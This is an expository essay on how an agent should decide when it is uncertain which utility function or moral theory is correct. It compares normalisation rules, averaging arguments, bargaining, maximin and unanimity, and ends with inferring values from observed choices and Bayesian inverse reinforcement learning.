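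The assumption that de Blanc finds most questionable is that utility depends only on perceptions, as if people cared about perceiving their families and not about the families themselves. Even so, the argument carries over to candidate utility functions. If the candidates include "staples, multiplied by the output of program n" for every program that produces a number, and a program can compute a lower limit for their probabilities, then weight times scale is at least 1 infinitely often. A proper prior therefore needs either a common bound on the scales or scales that grow slowly enough compared with the weights. (Bounded utilities, however, always leave room for a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.)

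### Equal range and equal variance

The candidates' preferences do not determine their scales, so designers need a rule that does. The simplest rule gives every candidate the same range. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories. Under his proposal, the highest value available in a decision is the same for every theory, and so is the lowest. He compared this to counting every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel.

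The rule makes the agent's choice depend on options it would never take. Suppose the workshop can also melt down its stock of clips, an outcome that candidate 1 values at −1 and candidate 2 at 0. Rescaling candidate 1's values from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 gives clips 1, the mixture 0.8 and staples 0.5. With q = 0.5, staples score 0.75, the mixture 0.7 and clips 0.5. The agent switches from the mixture to staples because it can now melt down clips.

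Taking the range over all conceivable options avoids that switch but has other problems. Some theories have no best or worst option, so they have no range. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best option is saving ten billion lives and whose worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She is 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and sorts nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden. Giving the two theories equal ranges makes a lie as bad on the second as agony for ten billion people is on the first. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that this would hold even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

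They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's numbers from their mean. A theory is indifferent if it assigns every option the same number, and it then has no influence on the choice. When theories are plotted as points, with one coordinate per option, each theory's distance from the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Equal variance therefore gives each theory what they call "equal say". It also reduces the influence of Sophie's absolute rule, which has a large variance for its range because it puts almost every option at one extreme or the other.

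But variance depends on how one counts the options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories assign 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22 to four options, and both have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two that don't differ in any important way, the variances become 59.2 and about 66.2, so the second theory's values have to be scaled down to match the first's variance. MacAskill and colleagues answer that each option should have a size, which is divided among its parts when the option is split. This solves the problem only if the agent knows the sizes. An agent who doesn't know them has no more reason to prefer one set of sizes than to prefer one prior.

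Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, reports another fault in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose the agent will learn the colour of the ink on a document before it acts, and no candidate depends on the colour. A policy chosen at random now makes a separate choice for each colour, so good and bad results partly cancel and the variance falls, although the stakes are the same. Equal range passes this test and all his others, except some that every rule fails. Armstrong still doubts that the worst possible policy should matter, and worries that letting it matter invites extortion.

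### Random policies, random dictators and dollars

Armstrong at first favoured a rule that scales the candidates so that the best policy for each one beats the average result of a random policy by the same amount. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the unit that such a rule sets as a price. Under Armstrong's rule, the unit is the most utility that someone with that candidate utility function would pay to take control from a random process. Under equal range, it is the most they would pay to take control from an enemy who wants the opposite of what they want.

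He later gave up the random policy because nobody can define it exactly. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives the example of a machine that types random letters. It will type "A" more often than a longer command, but that is no reason to give more weight to the option that "A" selects. A random policy may also do things that make no sense under any candidate. He replaced it with a "random dictator", which picks a candidate according to the agent's probabilities and follows that candidate's best policy. This default does not depend on how the options are labelled or how many copies of each there are.

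The random dictator method counts each candidate's probability twice. With q = 0.9 in the workshop, the random dictator makes only clips nine times in ten, which is 0.1 worse than the best policy for candidate 1 and 0.9 worse for candidate 2. Dividing each candidate by its shortfall multiplies candidate 1 by 10 and candidate 2 by about 1.1. The agent then applies its probabilities again, which gives candidate 1 a loudness of about 0.99. When two candidates conflict directly, as here, the procedure squares the odds between them, so the agent switches from the mixture to clips at a q of about 0.55 instead of 0.6. Armstrong acknowledges the double counting and says that the obvious fixes make the scales change abruptly when probabilities change slightly.

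A reply to the same post describes a problem for any agent that fixes its scales in advance. Suppose the agent sets the scales of total utilitarianism and a rival theory while unsure how many lives the universe can support. It will then put nearly all its effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller. Armstrong suggests setting the scales separately for each possible size, but notes that this would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

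Another suggestion, from the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to make one dollar worth the same on every candidate. This keeps the scale close to the decisions the agent faces rather than to an imaginary utopia or catastrophe. But a candidate on which money hardly matters then gets an enormous scale. The person who suggested the rule also found a feedback problem. Suppose a candidate values some goal, and each extra dollar spent on that goal adds less than the one before. When the agent spends less on the goal, the next dollar becomes worth more, so the rule shrinks the candidate's scale and the agent spends even less, until in the limit it spends nothing.

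In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017), Armstrong also looked for an argument that would fix the scales without any such choice. Cotton-Barratt replied that he suspected Armstrong was "getting something for nothing". He thought the assumption that fixes the scales was probably hidden in how the argument matches one set with another, since the sets could have been matched differently.

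### Grounds for comparing moral theories

Rules of this kind use only the pattern of a candidate's numbers, but sometimes the content of two moral theories seems to settle how they compare. MacAskill and colleagues describe two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare, only one of which also counts animals. If an animal's life is worth half a human's, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the theory that counts only humans and 500 on the theory that includes animals. It seems natural to count the 100 humans as 100 on both. Equal range instead scales down the theory that includes animals until the humans are worth only 20 on it.

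Other theories share content but have no obvious common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Nine more years for someone who has lived 16 are worth 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view. For someone who has lived 64 years, they are still worth 9 on the utilitarian view but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian view. If the theories are scaled to give the same value to saving the younger person, they give different values to saving the older one.

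Some philosophers conclude that most theories cannot be compared at all. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, quotes John Broome, who likens averaging total and average utilitarianism to averaging a distance and a speed. Riedener considers several possible grounds for comparison and finds fault with each of them:

- The agent's own view of how the theories compare could settle the matter. But then it could decide on a whim that pleasure would be 113.27 times as valuable if beauty were valuable too, and nobody could say it was mistaken.
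- There could be facts about how valuable pleasure would be if a different theory were true. Tarsney defends this for theories with shared content. Riedener asks what could make such facts true, and observes that many theories share too little for the proposal to cover them.
- Each theory could specify how strongly one ought to feel about an outcome, such as how disappointed to be by a broken promise. But if two people care about the same things in the same proportions and one feels everything more intensely, that person seems to be more emotional, not mistaken about value.

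Riedener nevertheless rejects the conclusion that no comparisons hold. He imagines an agent that gives 99% probability to the theory that only pleasure has value and 1% to the theory that only beauty does. The agent can either give up a small sketch by Paul Klee so that a million people have long and happy lives, or save the sketch and let them live in torture. Almost everyone would say it should give up the sketch. If the agent acts on the probability-weighted average of the two theories' values, anyone who says so accepts a limit on the scales. Losing the sketch can count on the beauty theory for at most 99 times as much as a million people living in torture rather than happily counts on the pleasure theory.

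## Why average, and what the rival rules do instead

An agent needs to put candidate utility functions on a common scale only if it adds their utilities together. Several decision rules avoid this addition, so the claim that an agent with a proper prior must act on its average utility function needs a defence. One defence applies the standard axioms of choice to uncertainty about values, and another starts from the preferences that all the candidates share.

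### The right candidate as an unknown fact

People use the same decision theory for the weather as for elections. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, counts this in favour of averaging, because uncertainty about moral theories should be treated like any other uncertainty unless someone finds a relevant difference. Makins imagines a lottery winner who gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, on which donating to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and helping relatives is worth 10. The winner gives the other 0.6 to a family-centred theory, on which the two options are worth 40 and 60 respectively. The averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the winner should donate.

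We can turn the analogy into an argument with four premises.

1. Which candidate is right is a fact that the agent does not know, and it has a probability for each possibility.
2. The agent has preferences among gambles whose prizes combine an outcome with a fact about which candidate is right, such as "clips, when clips are what matters".
3. These preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
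4. On the assumption that a given candidate is right, the agent ranks gambles as that candidate does.

Premises 2 and 3 give the agent a single function U(u, o), the value of outcome o when candidate u is right. By premise 4, U(u, o) and u(o) rank gambles over outcomes identically, so they can differ only in zero and unit. Hence U(u, o) = k(u) × u(o) + c(u), with k(u) positive, and the expected value of an action is

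Σ P(u) k(u) E[u | a] + Σ P(u) c(u).

The second sum is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The agent therefore acts on an average of the candidate utility functions, where k(u) sets the scale of each.

The argument does not determine the number k(u), which depends on whether the agent would rather have, say, clips if clips matter or staples if staples matter. Makins proposes that agents ask how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. This proposal also covers moral codes such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without giving them numbers. But it lets the agent's desires set the scales, so it is open to Riedener's objection that an agent could settle them on a whim.

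Some philosophers reject the analogy itself and hold that people ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if they don't know which theory that is. An agent that has to choose before it finds out can't follow this advice. Other critics reject one of the four conditions on preferences, usually completeness (about comparing any two gambles) or independence (about mixing in a third gamble).

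### Serving every candidate

*A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to average that does not assume these conditions for the agent as a whole. The theorem, which the post credits to Armstrong, is about policies, meaning complete plans for everything the agent will do. With finitely many candidates, the argument is as follows.

1. Each candidate scores a policy by its expected utility, which is finite.
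2. The agent can toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between any two policies, and no candidate cares about the toss itself.
3. The agent should not follow a policy if another scores at least as high on every candidate and higher on at least one.
4. Therefore the agent's policy should maximise Σ c(u) V(u), where V(u) is the policy's score on candidate u and the weights c(u) are non-negative and not all zero.

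The last step uses the same separating boundary as the earlier proof about actions that some prior can make best.

Premise 3 rules out the mixture in the workshop with worse machines, because a coin toss between clips and staples scores higher there on both candidate utility functions. For example, the mixture might score 0.4 on each and the toss 0.5. Someone might still like the mixture because it guarantees a little of both products, but that guarantee adds nothing to the score on either candidate.

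The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem about groups in 1955. As Hänni (2023) explains in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, the theorem assumes that each member's preferences meet the four conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant. Some weights could be negative, since a group that always wanted the opposite of its members would also meet these assumptions. Negative weights are ruled out by also assuming that the group ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every member does.

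Moral theories can take the place of the group's members in Harsanyi's theorem, though Hänni warns that deontology may not amount to rational preferences over outcomes. Harsanyi assumes that the group already satisfies the axioms, so his theorem gives the same weights for all the group's choices. *A fungibility theorem* assumes less and gives weights only for one policy chosen from one set.

### What the theorem leaves open

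The weights in *A fungibility theorem* need not be the agent's probabilities. In the original workshop, where the mixture scores 0.6 on each candidate, an agent might be 90% sure of candidate 1 and still make the mixture. No available policy is better on both candidates, and the mixture maximises the weighted sum of the two scores when each weight is one half. The agent could call this averaging if it gave candidate 2 nine times the scale of candidate 1, because only the product of probability and scale affects the choice.

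Wei Dai pointed out in reply to the post that an agent can also satisfy the theorem without averaging. Suppose the workshop can make only clips or only staples, and the agent always tosses a fair coin to choose between them. With the usual scores of 1, the coin toss maximises a weighted sum only if the two weights are equal. If the staple machine slows to half speed, making staples scores 0.5 on candidate 2, and the coin toss maximises the sum only if the weights are 1/3 on candidate 1 and 2/3 on candidate 2. The agent never picks a policy that another beats on both candidates, but no single set of weights describes its behaviour in both cases.

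The post's author replied that the agent should choose one policy for all the situations it might face. If it thinks its machine is equally likely to be fast or slow, always tossing the coin scores 0.5 on candidate 1 and 0.375 on candidate 2. Making staples when the machine is fast and clips when it is slow scores 0.5 on both. The reply is a good answer for an agent that can commit in advance, but the weights then depend on what the agent expects to face. Finding them may also require first choosing a policy by some other method. The two eventually agreed that an agent whose policy maximises a weighted sum does not have to calculate that sum.

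Another commenter objected to the premise about serving every candidate, using the example of someone who values food and water. This person can have either 100 units of each or 1,000 units of just one, chosen by a coin toss. The toss is better for both values in expectation, at 500 units each, but the person soon dies of thirst or hunger. The example shows that the list of values should have included survival. The objection is weaker against an agent that is unsure which candidate is right, because each candidate is already a complete account of what matters, including how food and water combine.

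So the theorem requires only that some set of weights would favour the agent's overall policy. To justify averaging with its own probabilities, the agent also needs the first argument, including independence. The rival rules differ in how they treat probabilities and scales, as the original workshop shows.

| Rule | Choice at q = 0.55 | Choice at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the candidates | Mixture | Clips |
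| Follow the most probable candidate | Clips | Clips |
| Maximise the worst score | Mixture | Mixture |
| Minimise the greatest regret | Mixture | Mixture |
| Bargain between the candidates | Mixture | Clips with probability 0.75, otherwise mixture |
| Act only on unanimous rankings | No verdict | No verdict |

### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory is philosophers' name for the rule of following the most probable theory. The rule's main attraction is that it never compares numbers across theories. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) considers a choice in which a slightly more probable theory assigns 5 to one option and 4 to another, while its rival assigns them 1 and 4. The second option looks better because it gains three units on the rival theory and loses only one on the favourite. Defenders answer that this comparison assumes the two theories'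 units can be converted into each other, which they doubt.

A theory can also lose first place when it is split into versions, as happened to the candidate that favoured clips. Defenders reply that two versions count as one theory if the agent is certain that they will never recommend different actions. But a clip-maker who may one day have to choose between steel and brass cannot be certain of that.

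Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in earlier work with Olle Torpman, but now rejects it because of a case that needs no exchange rate. Suppose an agent gives two theories equal probability and expects news that will raise one of them to 0.6. The agent will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory the news favours and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory takes the first option each time. If theory 1 is true, the news favours it with probability 0.6, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The calculation for theory 2 is the same. Always taking the second option is worth 4 on both theories, so My Favourite Theory's plan is worse on both.

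An agent could avoid this by choosing a plan before the news arrives and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that nothing makes the earlier moment special. Rules that give every theory equal range or equal variance over the options available at the time fail in the same case. The case is a strong argument against refusing all comparisons between theories, but it does not show which comparisons are right.

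Under total ignorance the rule gives no guidance. A flat weighting over all utility functions has no most probable member.

### The worst score and the greatest regret

Maximin chooses the action with the highest worst score. In the original workshop, making only clips or only staples could score 0, while the mixture always scores 0.6. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action, across all the candidates, is smallest. Making only clips or only staples can fall short by 1, while the mixture falls short by at most 0.4.

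Both rules are appealing because they need no prior, so the decision doesn't depend on an arbitrary one. But an agent following either rule would make the mixture even if it were 99.9% sure that only clips mattered. A defender could drop candidates below some probability threshold, but then the choice would depend on both the threshold and the prior.

The rules also depend on conventions in the candidates' numbers. Adding 1 to all of candidate 2's numbers raises the worst score of making only clips to 1, while the mixture's worst score stays at 0.6, so maximin switches to clips. Averaging would still choose the same action. Added constants don't affect minimax regret, but changes of scale can. Tripling candidate 1's numbers raises the mixture's greatest regret to 1.2, while that of making only clips stays at 1, so an agent choosing among the three actions by this rule now makes only clips.

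An option the agent does not take can also change its regrets. Suppose the workshop could trade its wire for a large delivery of staples, which would score −0.1 on candidate 1 and 2 on candidate 2. Among the pure actions, the greatest regrets are then 2 for clips, 1.4 for the mixture, 1.1 for the trade and 1 for staples. The agent switches from the mixture to staples because of a trade it turns down. Defenders can say that a better alternative gives the agent more to regret, which may describe how people feel, but that is a poor reason to change production.

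Maximin can also choose an action that does not maximise any weighted average of the utility functions. In the workshop where the mixture scores 0.4, a maximin agent that cannot randomise makes the mixture, because the alternatives could score 0. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the alternatives, and judges the toss by its expected score, it prefers the toss to the mixture.

If every utility function is a candidate, each action has arbitrarily low scores and arbitrarily large regrets, so an agent can't choose by maximizing its worst score or minimizing its greatest regret. Both rules can be applied if each candidate's lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Suppose the outcomes are clips, staples, drawing pins and a burnt-down workshop, and the agent can choose any gamble over them. The worst candidate for a gamble assigns 1 to its least likely outcome and 0 to the rest. The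 worst score is therefore the probability of the least likely outcome, and the greatest regret is 1 minus that probability. Oddly, both rules then require the agent to give every outcome a probability of 1/4, including the fire. Averaging with a symmetric prior at least allows the agent to make clips, because it ranks that option and the gamble equally.

### Bargaining between candidates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as if they were people negotiating over what the agent should do. They use a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which chooses the action, possibly a randomised one, that maximises

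Π (E[u | a] − d(u))^P(u).

Here d(u) is candidate u's score at the disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail. An action qualifies only if it gives every candidate u a score of at least d(u).

The rule needs no common scale. Doubling candidate 1's numbers multiplies every action's product by the same factor, and an added constant cancels when we subtract d(u). Splitting a candidate into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

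In the workshop, suppose that disagreement scores 0 on each candidate. Bargaining then selects the mixture when q is between 0.4 and 0.6, as averaging does with equal scales. Above 0.6 it randomises, selecting the mixture with probability 2.5 × (1 − q) and only clips otherwise. It never selects only clips with certainty unless q is 1, because that would give candidate 2 a gain of zero and reduce the product to zero.

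But nobody is negotiating, so no fact settles what would happen if the negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst available score for each theory, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or the result of doing nothing. The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose that doing nothing leaves a clip machine running, which scores 0.6 on candidate 1 and 0 on candidate 2. With equal probabilities and this disagreement point, the agent no longer makes the mixture for certain, but tosses a fair coin to decide between making the mixture and making only clips.

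Splitting a decision into parts can also change the result. In one of their examples, Jenny gives equal probability to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people.

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
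| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst available scores as the disagreement point, she tosses a fair coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over all four combinations at once, she lets the two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. Averaging picks that combination whether she takes the choices separately or together. An agent can never consider every decision of its life at once, so bargaining's dependence on how choices are grouped is a serious practical defect.

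Many people would compromise by splitting a charitable budget between causes favoured by different theories. Bargaining can recommend this even when each theory values every additional dollar equally. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it then ranks the split no higher than a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause. Few people who want to split the budget would agree. Bargaining can also rank a coin toss between two equally good options above either option, which violates independence.

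Bargaining handles theories with low probability and enormous stakes better than averaging does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer, but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. Under averaging, she could have to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. If she instead bargains between two causes, with the worst outcome for each as the disagreement point, insects get only a share equal to her small probability that they can suffer. With other disagreement points, the improbable theory can still dominate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of averaging, but regard such cases as the best reason to disagree with them.

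Under total ignorance, the exponents in the bargaining product add up to infinity. A symmetric proper prior avoids this, but if disagreement means the worst outcome for each candidate utility function, the agent again gives all outcomes equal chances, including the fire. This is because swapping outcomes never changes the logarithm of the product, and that logarithm is higher for even gambles than for uneven ones.

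### Acting only where the candidates agree

A more cautious agent might rank one action above another only if every candidate utility function does. This rule uses neither probabilities nor scales. In the workshop, the agent would choose the coin toss over a mixture that scores 0.4, but if the mixture scored 0.6, it could not choose among the three products. Under total ignorance, it could not rank any two different gambles, because some utility functions favour each. Unlike the flat prior, though, the rule doesn't involve subtracting infinite totals.

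Eckersley (2018) argues that this kind of indecision is appropriate for systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. Ethicists have proved that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain combinations of strong moral intuitions. Eckersley therefore recommends uncertain objectives, either a partial ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared or a probability distribution over complete rankings. An agent unsure which action is better could then do nothing, ask a person or choose at random.

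The impossibility theorems also set a minimum amount of uncertainty. Suppose the intuitions require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these requirements, so under any distribution over rankings, the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1. At least one requirement therefore fails with probability 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n requirements, the bound is 1/n.

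An agent that has assigned probabilities to rankings still needs a rule for choosing between options. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, each with probability 2/3. If the agent preferred whichever option in each pair was more likely to be better, its preferences would form a cycle.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will tend to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly will not. The second conjecture depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty. If it assigns probabilities to utility functions and acts on their weighted average, it still has a settled objective.

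Partial rankings cause a problem when an agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose it plans a mixture that scores 0.6 on each candidate, then switches to making only staples, which the candidates do not unanimously rank above or below the mixture. Later it switches to a mixture that scores 0.5 on each. Neither switch breaks the unanimity rule, but both candidates rank the final plan below the original one. The agent can protect itself by refusing any option that every candidate ranks below something it has already given up. Its choices then depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson considers implausible in a rule for moral uncertainty.

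### Sets of priors

An agent can express partial ignorance by keeping a set of priors instead of one, an approach called imprecise probability. The unanimity rule can then rank options in more cases. If the agent thinks only that q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the mixture, which scores 0.6, beats clips and staples under every prior in the set. If q could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, no option is best under every prior. The agent could then maximise the lowest expected score, which again favours the mixture.

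*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies imprecise probability to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI combines hypotheses about what it will observe, some of which predict only the beginning of a history. Suppose one such hypothesis gives the next observation a probability of 0.3 of being X and 0.5 of being Y, leaving 0.2 unassigned. A common interpretation is that the agent dies with probability 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the agent is instead totally ignorant of how the history continues in that case. It should then consider every distribution that gives X at least 0.3 and Y at least 0.5.

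They calculate expected utility under these incomplete weights with the Choquet integral. For a utility function f that is never negative, this is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the weight of the histories with a utility of at least b. If X leads to a utility of 0 and Y to 1, this weight is 0.5 for every b between 0 and 1, so the integral is 0.5. That is also the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. For the weights they use and bounded utilities, the Choquet integral always equals this minimum, so an agent that maximises it is using maximin over the set.

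The two interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a perilous action either gives a reward of 2 or ends the predictions, each with probability 1/2. Successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always acting safely is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking the perilous action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the lowest possible reward from then on is still 1, so the perilous policy is worth 4/3. When zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation has zero reward at every step.

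Wyeth and Hutter's agent knows its utility function and is ignorant only of how its history will continue, so applying their method to candidate utility functions would be a further step. If the agent assigned 0.3 to candidate 1 and 0.5 to candidate 2 and left 0.2 unassigned, clips would score 0.3, staples 0.5 and the mixture 0.6. If it left everything unassigned, its set would contain every prior, and the rule would become ordinary maximin, with the same dependence on constants and scales. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute that probability, which would give the agent a single distribution again.

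## How evidence changes the prior, and what it leaves unchanged

Enough evidence can make the choice of prior stop mattering, which would help an agent that cannot find a neutral one. In statistics, two people with different proper priors usually reach nearly the same estimate after seeing enough of the same data. Evidence about values can have this effect too, but only where the candidate utility functions predict different evidence. Some candidates predict exactly the same evidence but favor different actions.

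### Learning from a customer's choices

Suppose that the agent in the workshop wants to adopt a customer's utility function, and watches her choose repeatedly between a paperclip and a staple. Let d be her utility for a clip minus her utility for a staple. She sometimes picks the option she likes less. On each occasion, independently of the others, she takes the clip with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

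She chooses at random if d is 0, and takes the clip about 73% of the time if d is 1 and 95% of the time if d is 3. Scale now affects how well a candidate fits the evidence, because doubling d makes her choices more consistent.

The agent starts with a flat prior on d. After it has seen k clips and m staples, the weight on each value of d is pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. Since p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as d changes, the total weight over all values of d is

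∫₀¹ pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ dp.

The integral is infinite if m is 0, because the integrand grows like 1/(1 − p) near p = 1. It is also infinite if k is 0, because the integrand grows like 1/p near p = 0. The posterior is therefore proper exactly when the customer has chosen each product at least once. For three clips and one staple, the posterior density of p is 3p², and the mean of d = ln p − ln(1 − p) is −1/3 + 11/6 = 1.5.

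If a customer always takes the clip, the posterior stays improper, because the weight approaches 1 as d grows and the total can be finite only if the weight shrinks towards zero. The expected difference is then plus infinity, whether the agent has seen one choice or a million. The agent correctly ranks clips above staples, but it would also accept any finite loss elsewhere for a slightly better chance of a clip instead of a staple. If the customer also always chooses blue boxes over red ones, a plan that gains a little on clips and loses a little on boxes has an expected difference of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

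The agent could wait for a contrary choice to make the flat prior usable, but the stronger her preference, the longer this takes on average. If d is 5, she takes the staple about once in 149 choices, and if d is 10, about once in 22,000.

### How much the width of a proper prior matters

A proper prior avoids the infinite total, but after consistent choices the estimate can depend mostly on the prior. The table shows what an agent concludes under each of four normal priors on d, all with mean 0.

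| Standard deviation of the prior | Mean of d after three clips | Probability that the next choice is a clip | Mean of d after three clips and one staple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 80.7 | 0.997 | 1.50 |

After three clips, the agents with the two widest priors nearly agree about what the customer will do next, but their estimates of how much she cares differ by a factor of nine. A single staple brings those estimates within 0.04 of each other. With plenty of mixed evidence, even the narrowest prior does little harm. After 73 clips and 27 staples, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a mean of about 0.96, and one with a standard deviation of 100 gives about 1.01.

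Disagreement about the size of d matters whenever agents must choose between clips and something else. Suppose each agent knows that a drawing pin is worth 5 more than a staple. After the same three choices, agents whose priors had standard deviations of 1 and 3 make pins, while those with 10 and 100 make clips.

Some proper priors still give an infinite posterior mean. One is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails that fall only like 1/d². Statisticians have recommended it for logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes that includes the customer's choice rule as a simple case. After three clips the likelihood is close to 1 for large d, so the agent has to integrate d × 1/d² = 1/d, whose integral is infinite. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) proves the general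 result that, with independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient lacks a finite posterior mean exactly when its own variable is enough to separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. The paper recommends priors with lighter tails, such as the normal.

### Options that nobody has compared

With more than two products, more contrary choices are needed to make the total weight under a flat prior finite. For every way of dividing the products into two groups, the customer must have chosen a product from each group over a product from the other at least once. If she has never chosen anything in the second group over anything in the first, raising the utilities of the whole first group by the same amount makes none of her choices less likely. The weight then never falls as those utilities rise, so the total is infinite.

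If a customer ranks clips above staples and staples above pins, and always chooses accordingly, the posterior stays improper however many choices she makes. If she instead chooses a clip over a staple, a staple over a pin and a pin over a clip, those three choices make the posterior proper, even though they are circular. *Propriety of posterior distribution for dichotomous quantal response models* (Chen and Shao, 2001) gives the exact conditions for a proper posterior when there are two possible responses and the prior is uniform. *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors* (Speckman, Lee and Sun, 2009) does the same for choices among several options by people who maximise utility.

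Sports statisticians meet the same difficulty when they use this choice rule to rate teams. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) fits it to the first 262 games of a professional basketball season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost every game, so no finite rating was low enough for them, and the paper's plot of the best-fitting ratings omits them. The paper solves this by multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from how informative the data would be at each value of the unknown quantities. With this prior, the best-fitting value of d after three clips in the workshop is ln 7, or about 1.95. But with several products, the prior depends on which comparisons the customer makes, so changing the questions would change the agent's opinion about values before it heard any answers.

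If she has never compared pins with anything, her other choices do not change the agent's weights on the utility of a pin, because the likelihood of those choices does not contain that utility. With a flat prior, the agent cannot rank pins. With a normal prior with mean 0, it values a pin exactly as much as a staple, but only because it set the mean to 0. An agent that uses one flat prior over all the utilities cannot even compare clips with staples, because the infinite weight on pins multiplies both the positive and the negative part of the difference.

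### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a matter of updating a prior. An expert moves between a finite number of states, each with an unknown reward, and the learner knows where each action leads. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

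exp(α Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. With two actions and α = 1, this is the customer's choice rule, and d is the difference in Q.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A learner who is "completely agnostic" can use a uniform prior that lets the reward in each state lie anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax. A learner who does not want to choose Rmax "can try the improper prior" that gives every reward function a weight of 1. They do not check whether this leads to a proper posterior, and it never does. Adding the same constant to the reward in every state changes every Q by the same amount, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. The posterior is therefore constant along infinitely long lines of reward functions, and its total is infinite whatever the expert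 does. The learner could fix one state's reward at 0, but the posterior would still be improper if the expert never made a mistake, as with the consistent customer.

The bounded version gives a proper posterior, but the learner has to choose Rmax, and that choice can greatly affect the posterior. In the customer's case, the posterior mean of d after three clips is 5.6 with a uniform prior between −10 and 10, and 50.7 with a uniform prior between −100 and 100.

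Means matter here because Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the learner minimises its expected loss over the posterior by following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. That function is the average utility function again, now weighted by the posterior.

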